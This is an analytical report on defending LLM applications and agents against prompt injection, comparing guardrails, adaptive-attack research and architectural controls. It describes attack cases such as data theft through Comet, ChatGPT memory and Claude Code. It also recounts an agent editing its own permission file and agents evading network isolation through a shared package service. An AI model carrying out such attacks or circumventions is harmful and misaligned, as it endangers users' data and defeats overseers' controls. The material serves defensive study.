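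In 2024 Brauchler had similarly judged that canaries were not a "particularly strong" check. A canary is a random value that an application puts in the model's instructions and checks for in each reply. If the value is missing, something has probably changed the model's behaviour, and the server can withhold the reply.

The comparison is imperfect because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. Good architecture can only limit the damage from an attack. It still matters more than it does on a website, because the underlying flaw remains exploitable by any attack that gets past the filter.

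### Other reasons the firms give

Firms also put architecture first because its flaws can do more harm than a jailbreak. Brauchler tells clients that risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their assets are greater than reputational risk. If a shopping assistant's order lookup doesn't check whose order it is, a customer can read strangers' addresses, which is more harmful than getting the assistant to write an offensive poem. This reasoning suits business assistants better than general chatbots, whose forbidden answers may help someone hurt other people.

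A jailbreak can also be one step in a more serious attack. Bishop Fox describes chains that start with a weakness in the model, continue through an agent's excessive permissions and end with an exposed cloud credential. Removing those permissions breaks the chain whatever text the attacker used, so a consultant who finds such a chain will usually want to remove them.

Tests of a model also give inconsistent results. Bishop Fox says the same input can produce different results depending on timing, earlier messages or slight changes in phrasing, so its testers keep full transcripts. In the Comet audit, Trail of Bits found that one exploit worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent identified the text as fraudulent.

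This instability makes a clean test result hard to interpret. If an attack works 2% of the time and a tester runs it 50 times, there is about a 36% chance that every attempt fails (0.98^50). The client then cannot tell whether a repair worked or the tester was unlucky. A permission check normally returns the same result each time, so one retest can confirm that a particular hole is closed.

Architectural flaws are also easier to act on. When a tester reports that a refund function doesn't check who owns the order, the developer knows which code to change. Blocking the text of a reported jailbreak doesn't stop an attacker from writing a new one. However, some architectural repairs make an agent less capable. CaMeL, for instance, completes fewer ordinary tasks than an unrestricted agent.

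Brauchler's last reason is cost. In 2024 he pointed out that models respond slowly and that testers have to read a lot of generated text and lacked advanced tools. With design documents, a client could get the same coverage for less money or more coverage for the same money. He therefore expected the best tests of AI systems to include more architecture review than ordinary penetration tests do.

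Automation has since weakened the cost argument. Kroll uses its own language models to attack clients' models, and Bishop Fox automates multi-turn jailbreak attempts because doing them by hand is impractical. But Bishop Fox also says that automated tools don't connect findings across layers or judge their effect on the business, and that access to source code "materially improves what testing can find".

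### Whether the firms profit from the advice

The firms may also have a commercial reason to emphasise architecture, since they sell architecture reviews, although this is an inference and none of them states it. NCC Group's *AI Security Testing Services* describes threat modelling as work in which its consultants interview the client's experts and study the documentation. That takes skilled people, whereas software can run a list of known jailbreaks cheaply.

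Commercial interest doesn't explain the preference very well, because the firms make money from either kind of work. Bishop Fox's post urging clients to invest in adversarial testing promotes its services as much as a post on architecture would. Include Security's advice to give a model less access can even reduce the hours a client needs to buy. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, a public body, also recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards.

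### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

The best evidence for distrusting guardrails comes from researchers, several of them at companies that make the models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack software not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

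Nasr and colleagues used attacks adapted to each defence. Three of their four methods were automatic. One used the model's gradients, one trained another model to write better attacks, and one kept and altered the most successful texts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. They chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked every success by hand.

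| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injection | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injection | 96% |
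| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | All cases tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The benchmark's own fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, in as little as 1% of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the automatic search.

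These rates are for attackers who had a lot of computing power and could revise their text repeatedly. In the filter tests, the automatic attacker could also see the filter's confidence score. A casual attacker would do worse, which is why Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited". The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker, for instance, got past PIGuard much less often.

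The study also leaves half of the firms' argument untested, because none of its 12 defences limits what a manipulated model can do. They all try either to detect hostile text or to make the model resist it. The results show that the usual guardrails fail under attack, but not how much better an architectural defence would do. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, an architectural defence, so they had a stake in that alternative.

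### Newer models

Models have become much harder to manipulate since those tests. Developers report this in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

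Opus 5 did better on the Gray Swan benchmark than Mythos 5, which in June had the best score Anthropic had yet seen. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card, notes a further improvement against indirect prompt injection. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and its card again includes tests of prompt injection in agents.

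OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the hostile text is in outside material that an agent reads on someone's behalf. The failure rate for indirect attacks is therefore 2.87%, which is 287 times the rate for direct attacks.

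The security vendor PromptArmor still reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers look for the cases the test left out.

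### Attackers who try again

A low failure rate protects less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, that chance passes 50% at 24 attempts and reaches about 95% at 100.

Real attempts are not independent, as February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts near-certain success well before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. In some situations, the attacks evidently fail however often they are repeated. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, still far above the rate for a single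 attempt.

The same model, without safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. So a single robustness score can mislead a developer who connects the model to a different environment from the one the tester used.

How often attackers can retry depends on the application. They can keep sending hostile emails, and an attack placed on a web page is repeated each time another assistant reads it. If 10,000 assistants read the page and 2.87% follow its instructions, 287 users are affected. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an application, where the victim will not notice the failures.

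Retrying is harder when the attacker gets no feedback, or when the operator notices failed tool calls and blocks the source. A defence that fails 2 or 3% of the time therefore gives real protection against opportunistic attackers, and it may be enough for an assistant that can only recommend films. It is poor protection for a company's payment system, where one successful attack could be very costly. If the application has removed the payment tool, the model cannot call it, however many times the attacker tries.

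### What firms report from client systems

Consultancies also support their advice with results from client work. Brauchler's slides report that testers ran their own code in a client's internal cloud environment, took control of administrators' sessions, and obtained administrator and default passwords through retrieval, the step in which an application finds documents and gives them to the model. In the Forgepoint interview, Bishop Fox also names running code on clients' servers among its most notable findings, and connects it with AI products that can access other tools.

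These outcomes are much worse than an offensive reply, so they support the claim that architecture determines the damage. But Brauchler chose them for a talk about the limits of guardrails, and his slides don't include how many clients had such flaws or which guardrails were in place.

The risk consultancy Kroll reports on an undated service page, *AI Security Testing*, that 92% of its AI assessments found a prompt injection vulnerability and that 80% of these vulnerabilities were high or medium risk. The page does not give the number of assessments. In *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), Kroll mentions more than 100 assessments in 2025 but says only that they "frequently" found prompt injection.

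If nearly every application has the weakness, a client learns little from having it found again. The client needs to know what an attacker could do with it, which varies considerably across Kroll's cases.

- A retailer's refund system approved a claim immediately, without the manual review it should have had, because of text the testers had added to a picture of a receipt.
- A health insurance assistant could generate a personalised guide containing malicious code, which might have let an attacker steal health data.
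- An online pharmacy's assistant gave inaccurate information about drugs after the testers got past its content filter.

The firms' advice fits the refund case best. Ordinary code could look up the purchase and refuse an automatic refund unless the record matched, whatever the model had read in the picture. The health guide also needs its output encoded so that a browser doesn't run it, which is an ordinary web defence. The pharmacy case is harder, because the assistant's job is to produce text and the text was wrong.

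Kroll does not always insist on separation. It assessed a telephone assistant that checked callers' identity by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. The assistant could see private records before it knew who was calling, so a successful injection might have disclosed them or let someone take over the account. Kroll still considered this within the client's risk tolerance because human staff had long followed the same procedure.

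None of these reports has a comparison group. Clients who pay for a test may be more worried or more careful than others. The firms choose which cases to publish, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking the findings. To show that architecture reduces harm, someone would have to compare similar applications built with and without the recommended controls, or test the same applications before and after a redesign. The published cases support only the weaker claim that serious flaws exist in real products.

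Public reports suggest that prompt injection also affects organisations beyond the consultancies' clients. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the Belgian security firm NVISO, cites HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Valid reports of prompt injection there grew by 540% in 2025. Part of that growth may reflect more AI products and more people testing them.

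### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits' audit of Comet gives more detail than the other field reports because Perplexity, the client, allowed its name to appear. The testers identified four techniques:

1. false instructions for summarising a page
2. fake security checks
3. text imitating system instructions
4. text imitating a request from the user.

They built five exploits from these techniques, alone or in combination, using each technique at least once. All five led to the Gmail theft described earlier.

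The last two techniques exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured, in which a model relies partly on style to judge who is speaking. Nasr and colleagues also found that most successful attacks on training-based defences imitated system instructions. A developer could train a model to recognise each imitation, but all five Comet exploits needed access to Gmail and the ability to send data out, so cutting off either would have stopped them all.

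The audit is equally good evidence for testing. The map of Comet's two trust zones showed which routes might carry private data, and the exploits proved that an attacker could use them. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work helped the company find and close the gaps before launch. The published account does not report how the finished product performed against the same attacks.

### Why firms still attack the model

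An architecture review can approve a sound design that the developers have built badly. In NCC Group's gatekeeper, for example, the code might fail to hide outside text in one request. The diagram wouldn't show that mistake, but a tester who attacks the running application is more likely to notice it.

Bishop Fox bases its case for adversarial testing on how models interpret language. One of its consultants gave a model a safety rule that children should not play with fire and asked for a version for adults. The model replied that adults should play with fire. A developer who checked only for a fixed list of forbidden phrases would probably miss such a failure. Bishop Fox therefore recommends automated tests for known problems, manual exploration for unexpected ones, and scenarios that resemble real use and misuse.

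NVISO describes a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. Its developers had tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation the tests did not include. For firms that favour architecture, such a failure is a reason to keep secrets out of the instructions. NVISO concludes instead that testers should define the limits of acceptable behaviour and look for ways to cross them, since no list of prompts can be complete.

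NVISO counts least privilege, an architectural control, among the necessary defences. It also recommends ordinary tests of the software around the model, such as checks on authentication and request limits. It treats security testing of high-risk AI systems as a legal expectation, citing the EU's AI Act, which requires these systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs or performance.

Trail of Bits, too, warns developers not to assume that training or content filters will stop a determined attacker. It recommends regular testing that includes social engineering and multi-step attacks. Nasr and colleagues add that testers should know how the defences work, because real attackers may find out. They also point out that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

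### When the answer itself does the harm

Jailbreak testing is the right test when the model's text is itself the danger. If a general chatbot explains how to make a weapon, or encourages a suicidal user, there may be no tool to remove or database to protect. Companies that release models to the public therefore have to test how easily people can get the models to produce forbidden content.

Some business applications have the same problem on a smaller scale. The pharmacy needs to know how often its assistant gives dangerous advice, which permission checks cannot measure. Another of Kroll's clients, a retailer, wants its chatbot to stick to product information and pass angry customers to a person, so Kroll is testing the chatbot's guardrails before launch.

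Jailbreak tests need attackers who adapt to the defense. The Circuit Breakers defense had looked strong until Nasr and colleagues broke it in every case they tried. Even a good test only estimates how often a model will fail, but that estimate helps a developer choose between two models or decide whether a filter is worth the ordinary questions it blocks. If even rare failures on a subject would be unacceptable, the developer may have to leave that subject to a person.

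## Where does the advice fall short for agents?

The advice falls short when an agent has to act on what it learns from untrusted text. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, or to connect an application to an outside service by following that service's documentation. The agent has to read that text and then change code based on it. Under NCC Group's rule, a model that has read a stranger's text may do only what the stranger could do, so the agent loses the tools it needs to change the code. If the developer leaves the tools in place, the stranger may be able to control them.

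*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines this conflict. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company Gray Swan AI and several American universities published it in May and have since revised it. Like the consultancies, they treat the model as an untrusted component and hold that the system around it must enforce the security rules. They then explain why such rules are hard to write for agents and identify the unsolved problems.

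The researchers compare agents with web browsers, which also load new instructions while they run. A site's owner decides which scripts a page includes, and the browser can restrict where scripts come from and isolate embedded content. Agents pick up instructions from tool descriptions, add-on skills and web pages, often because the user's request was incomplete. The source of these instructions is harder to establish, and there is no equally reliable way to isolate them.

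Some tasks avoid the conflict because an agent can do them without knowing what other users wrote. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks of this kind, posting comments and upvoting posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The paper's agent, Prudentia, hid all user-written text from the model that planned its actions. No attack succeeded, and no action needed a person's approval. Without this protection, attacks diverted the agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. Protection is harder when the next action depends on the hidden text, as with a bug report or an emailed to-do list.

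### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven published attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, and identifies which of five security principles each attack violated. The paper's summary table and its written case descriptions give slightly different counts.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks, by the summary table | Attacks, by the descriptions |
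|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy permits | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | Software checks every request against the policy | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the parts that enforce security | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 2 | 1 |

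The table and the description differ on an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, in which text in a document or website planted an instruction that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The table lists failures of tamper resistance and information flow. The description adds least privilege, because the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request called for it. The description of an attack on the code editor Cursor also adds two principles to those in the table, and the description of an attack on ChatGPT's Operator agent omits one that the table lists, the human weak link.

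All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, but almost any successful indirect prompt injection would, because the researchers apply the principle both to private data that leaks out and to outside instructions that the agent accepts. Ten of the eleven cases also come from EmbraceTheRed, the blog of security researcher J. Rehberger, which is among the paper's listed affiliations. The counts therefore cannot show how common each failure is across all attacks.

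A retrospective analysis can show that familiar principles apply to real failures and identify the missing check, but it cannot show that developers could have added the check and kept the product useful, because nobody built and tested the corrected versions. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty in several cases. For example, the coding agent Devin had a tool that could make any network port on its machine public, and an attacker used it to reach all of Devin's files. A fixed list of safe ports would have helped, but the right list might depend on what the user had asked for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, called guaranteed minimum privilege an open problem for agents.

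### Permissions that change with the task

An Android app's developer can usually work out in advance which permissions the app needs because its purpose is fixed, but a general-purpose agent gets a new purpose with every request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent needs it when the user asks to refund someone who paid them last week, but using it would be theft when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. Any fixed policy would get one of these requests wrong.

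A system called Sapien writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no outside text, and writes rules about which calls the agent may make and in what order. Ordinary code then checks each call against these rules. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy can require the agent to read the list of invoices first, then pay only Acme and only an amount that appears in the list.

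Sapien also handles tasks that depend on outside text. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, the first policy permits only fetching that page. Sapien then writes a second policy from the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the decision to the page, as though its text were part of the request. This is reasonable if only the user can edit the list, but a stranger who can edit it can add a task, and Sapien will write a policy that permits that task.

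Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that the attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy would still permit any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo's short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools, also chosen for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On longer office and software tasks, with one model, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the list 32.4%.

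More than a third of the attacks on longer tasks therefore remained possible. Attackers could achieve many of their goals using only tools that the task itself required. In one case, the user wanted a summary of interview feedback and the attacker wanted a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. Blocking the tool that writes the summary would also have blocked the task.

Sapien reduced task completion only slightly. Agents finished 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and across four models they completed 43 of 80 runs on the longer tasks, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures occurred because the policy-writing model had to guess about data it had not seen. One policy required a hotel to be named "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

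### Whether the policy is right

A program can enforce a policy perfectly even if the policy is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to letting a language model write security policies unchecked, because the policy may not match what the user meant. The researchers call for verified policy generation, in which software translates a request into formal rules and then checks the translation.

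Ideally, the request and the rules would permit exactly the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. No program can fully check this, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A request may also leave terms undefined, such as "trusted" websites. The researchers therefore leave open how to define the terms, how to make an imperfect check reliable enough, and how to limit the remaining difference between the request and the rules.

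Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, solves part of the problem. It checks each policy change with a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once. Only changes that add permissions need approval. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, in Progent's revised AgentDojo results, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. These results come from the default Auto-Approve setting, so they do not show how often a person would have to decide whether to approve a change.

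The solver compares the new policy with the old one, so it cannot detect that the first policy was based on a misreading of the request. Progent can also stop agents from completing many open-ended tasks, as Ma and colleagues found with one model.

Sapien protects the policy-writing model by keeping outside text away from it, but it relies on the tools' documentation being accurate. That assumption is weak for other companies' tools, because their descriptions can contain the hidden instructions Schneider warns about.

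### From a rule to an action

A company might want its agent to follow the rule "do not share sensitive data". The code that checks a tool call receives only a command, a file name or a network address, which doesn't show whether the data is sensitive or whether sending it counts as sharing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap. Older systems reduce it by enforcing rules at several levels. An operating system controls which files a browser may write, while the browser, which can distinguish websites, controls which sites receive its cookies. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level actions, without intermediate levels where code could check what the actions mean.

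One of the eleven attacks used this gap. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran a common network diagnostic command without asking. An attacker could use that command to send out secrets such as access keys. The developers' rule was sensible, but they had misjudged what one permitted command could do.

Checking the user's identity does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised. NCC Group's advice to attach the user's session to each call has the same limitation.

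Sapien lets a policy put a narrow question to a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model receives only the two texts and can only block an action that the other rules already permit. An attacker who deceives it can therefore get a misleading email sent to the approved recipient, but can't add a recipient or use another tool. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) found that yes-or-no policy engines often lost security, usefulness or both when the facts themselves were uncertain. It proposes calculating an upper limit on the risk that an action breaks the policy.

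Another option is to enforce blunt rules that code can check with certainty. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 combinations of model and coding software 89 programming tasks on a locked-down computer. The agents had no administrator rights and could reach only approved network addresses and write to only a few folders. Every combination completed fewer tasks under these restrictions. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The model whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost.

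Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the restrictions. For another 32, the benchmark's own solution stopped working and the researchers had to write a new one. The agents were not told about the restrictions and saw only ordinary errors when they ran into them, so the restrictions might hinder agents less at a company that explained its rules to them. The tests included no attackers and measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents.

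### Labels that spread

Under information-flow control, a result made from any untrusted input gets an untrusted label. For confidentiality, the label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

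If the agent then adds a document that only A and B may read, only B may see the result. After a long task, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone except its own user, even a sentence that came from a public page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. The labels spread because nobody can yet reliably determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the system has to assume that all of them did.

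Researchers are trying to make the labels more precise. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes earlier work that uses the context to choose less restrictive labels. Other proposed methods remove or alter one input at a time to test whether the agent's action changes. A mistake in either method could clear data that an attacker had influenced.

The established answer is to permit controlled exceptions. Declassification releases selected confidential data, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. NCC Group's type gating resembles endorsement limited to values such as numbers. An agent that has to follow a bug report needs a riskier kind of endorsement because the agent has to accept ordinary prose.

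Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole text. Suppose a harmless email contains ten tasks that each need a privileged action. The user would have to approve all ten actions if the agent read the email without endorsement, but endorsing the email first lets the agent carry them out without asking again. Prudentia also shows the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid reading untrusted text when the task does not require it.

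Kolluri and colleagues measured the benefit on AgentDojo by counting approval requests. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals for all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, an earlier system with the same security rules. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. With o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without any approval was as follows:

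| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Uses labels to decide when to ask | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the labels | 59.1% |

These figures weaken the complaint that label-based defences make agents less useful. Earlier label-based defences had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair because they allow the protected agent no approvals but treat everything the unprotected agent does as approved. Many commercial agents ask for approval before consequential actions, so fewer requests are a benefit.

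However, in the tests, people are assumed to approve harmless requests and stop hostile ones. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, gives good reason to doubt this. Endorsement also makes each decision more important. A user who wrongly approves one of ten actions permits one bad action, whereas a user who endorses a hostile email permits everything in it. Prudentia does not offer declassification, because Kolluri and colleagues think whether to release private data depends too much on the situation to be settled by one blanket decision.

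Digital signatures could help people decide what to endorse. An agent might give more weight to documentation signed by the company that runs a service, or to a code change from a known maintainer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature shows only where a text came from. A genuine maintainer can still make a mistake or pass on someone else's hostile text.

### Routes around the checks

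All these policies depend on complete mediation, the rule that no action can bypass the check. Sapien, for example, assumes that its code sees every tool call the agent proposes. In three of the eleven attacks, the harm happened partly outside the tool calls:

- Private data left Microsoft Copilot through a link in its reply, which the user clicked.
- A browser ran code from DeepSeek's output, which let an attacker take over the user's account.
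- A terminal, the window where programmers type commands, obeyed control codes in a model's output.

A monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed the last step of each attack. The consultancies' advice covers these cases fairly well because it tells developers to treat the model's output as untrusted and to list every program that uses it.

Indirect routes are harder to find than direct ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker, got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents could not contact the wider internet directly, but the service could do it for them. It also let them pass messages between test runs that were supposed to be isolated. A reviewer who checked only the agents' own connections would have thought the restriction was working.

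An agent that can run any command has many ways to do the same thing. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a coding agent that is not allowed to read files outside its project but could be tricked into writing a script that reads them. Enforcing the rule in the operating system prevents this, because the restriction also applies to every program the agent starts. But hostile text can still arrive through a permitted tool, such as one that fetches bug reports.

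The agent must also be unable to change the checks themselves. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without asking. An attacker could get the agent to add a command to that list and then run it. Making the file read-only for the agent would have prevented this. Even with complete checks, a hijacked agent could leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls, as Tiffany and colleagues note.

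### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who cannot track every label can instead limit what one agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that within a session an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, which usually means human approval. Meta presents the rule as temporary, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The rule resembles Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader because it includes changing data. The rule therefore covers an unwanted purchase or deletion as well as theft of information.

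Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a hostile message could direct to steal its user's private data. Removing A means the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders. Removing B means it works in a test environment with no private data. Limiting C means it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Each version blocks the theft but also removes part of what people want from an email assistant.

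The rule does not resolve the conflict over the bug report. An agent that reads a stranger's report, has access to private code and can change that code has all three properties. Meta's example of a coding agent keeps the last two properties and filters out text by untrusted authors, so it would never see a report from the public. The alternative is human supervision, but Meta acknowledges that some useful agents work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

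An agent may also change its properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it reads internal systems. The developer would also have to remove tools that change data, because any hostile text from the web would still be in the context window. Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or prevent lesser harms, such as a false answer.

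Developers can also divide one job among several narrower sessions. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a programmer who needs to search public forums to solve a technical problem. The first session reads the code and writes a research plan. The second searches the web without access to the code and writes up what it finds. The third uses those findings to fix the code. The third session still receives text that strangers may have influenced, so the protection depends on the programmer, who is supposed to read each document before passing it on.

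Permissions could become even narrower if software granted each one only when a task needed it and revoked it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question. This approach would suit occasional tasks better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, where the user would have to grant the same permissions repeatedly.

### Memory and other agents

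Starting a new session clears the agent's context window, but many agents also have long-term memory. The ChatGPT attack worked because an instruction from one session stayed in memory and affected later ones. An agent can therefore have property A in a session even if it reads nothing new from outside.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a strict rule for this. Anything a model writes after reading untrusted text is tainted, meaning the text may have influenced it. The output stays tainted in memory, and only a procedure outside the model can clear it. The rule is deliberately cautious because no program can decide in general whether a text influenced a later decision. An assistant that saves notes from web pages would soon start every session tainted, so the problem of spreading labels would return.

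In *Ghost in the Agent*, Wen (2026) tries to trace the influence more precisely with a system called NeuroTaint. It looks for cases where a model has reworded outside text, changed a decision because of it or recalled it from memory. In 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint detected routes from untrusted sources to privileged actions much better than FIDES did. It examines records after the agent has finished, so it can help a company find tainted memories but cannot block the first harmful action.

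A system that divides work among agents can also have all three properties as a whole, even if no single agent does. In Schneider's customer service example, the triage agent and the transaction agent could each satisfy the Rule of Two, yet an attacker reached the accounts by going through both. Schneider warns that agents often trust each other by default, and advises developers to trust a message from another agent only as much as the least trustworthy input that agent has received.

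Schneider also recommends preventing agents exposed to the public from instructing agents with high privileges. That would stop the triage agent from ordering a refund, although passing on refund requests may be part of its job. A safer design would let it pass on only an order number and a request type from a fixed list, and have ordinary code check whether the customer is owed a refund. This works for refunds but not for requests that nobody anticipated.

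*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on the authority that one agent can delegate to another. The limits lowered task success on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions. Real approval would be harder to provide than simulated approval when many agents work in parallel. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical for people to review every output in such systems.

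### What the consultancies acknowledge

NCC Group's article on architectures acknowledges only some of these difficulties. Schneider, an independent consultant, covers more of them in his 2026 slides.

| Difficulty | Brauchler's article on architectures | Schneider's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that change with the task | Offers state machines, mainly for known and rigid procedures | Recommends limiting access to the current task, but not how to work out the limits |
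| Turning a rule into a check | Not discussed | Recommends comparing the agent's actions with the original request |
| Spreading labels | Warns that tainted output taints later output, and hides it or converts it to a safe type | Recommends labelling inputs by source, but does not discuss excessive labelling |
| Routes around the checks | Warns about hostile text that reaches the main model, but not about shared services | Asks whether an attacker can reach any outbound route |
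| Long-term memory | Covers hiding text within a conversation only | Treats memory as a separate zone |
| Trust between agents | Restricts the data that models pass to each other | Treats messages from other agents as untrusted input |

Among other firms, Bishop Fox acknowledges the problem of direct calls to a tool's server, and Trail of Bits acknowledges that its same-origin rule is unfinished.

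The omissions in Brauchler's article matter more for general-purpose agents than for the applications it describes. A shopping assistant has a limited set of functions, so its developers can decide in advance which ones the model may use after reading a review. They cannot do this for an agent that accepts any request and finds new tools as it works. The article also does not report how many tasks its designs prevent or how many approvals they require, so a client cannot compare them with Sapien or Prudentia on either measure.

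## Does the advice cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker?

The advice only partly covers a model that misbehaves without an attacker. A model can make an error or pursue a goal that nobody gave it, even when everything in its context window comes from people the application trusts. Controls that limit what the model can do still work in that case, but controls that depend on whose text it has read do not. NCC Group has published one rule of each kind. The two rules produce much the same results when an attacker can reach the model, but different results when none can.

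### Two rules

The older rule underlies MATA, a method in which a reviewer replaces each model with an attacker. In 2024 Brauchler wrote that models "should instead be considered potential threat actors in every architecture's threat model". He put most emphasis on models that handle untrusted data. He said models that take arbitrary input should have no access to anything an attacker shouldn't reach, but added that for now this applies to "any model at all". Even a model that attackers cannot influence is too inconsistent to rely on.

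NCC Group's newer rule, from its 2025 article on design principles, gives models the same trust as "the author of the least trusted data source they read from". If every author is trusted, the model is trusted too. The firm's reason is that a model's behaviour is "entirely governed by the information supplied in its prompt (alongside its training)". But the rule does not account for training, which can leave a model with faults or goals that its developer never intended and that checking who wrote the prompt will not reveal.

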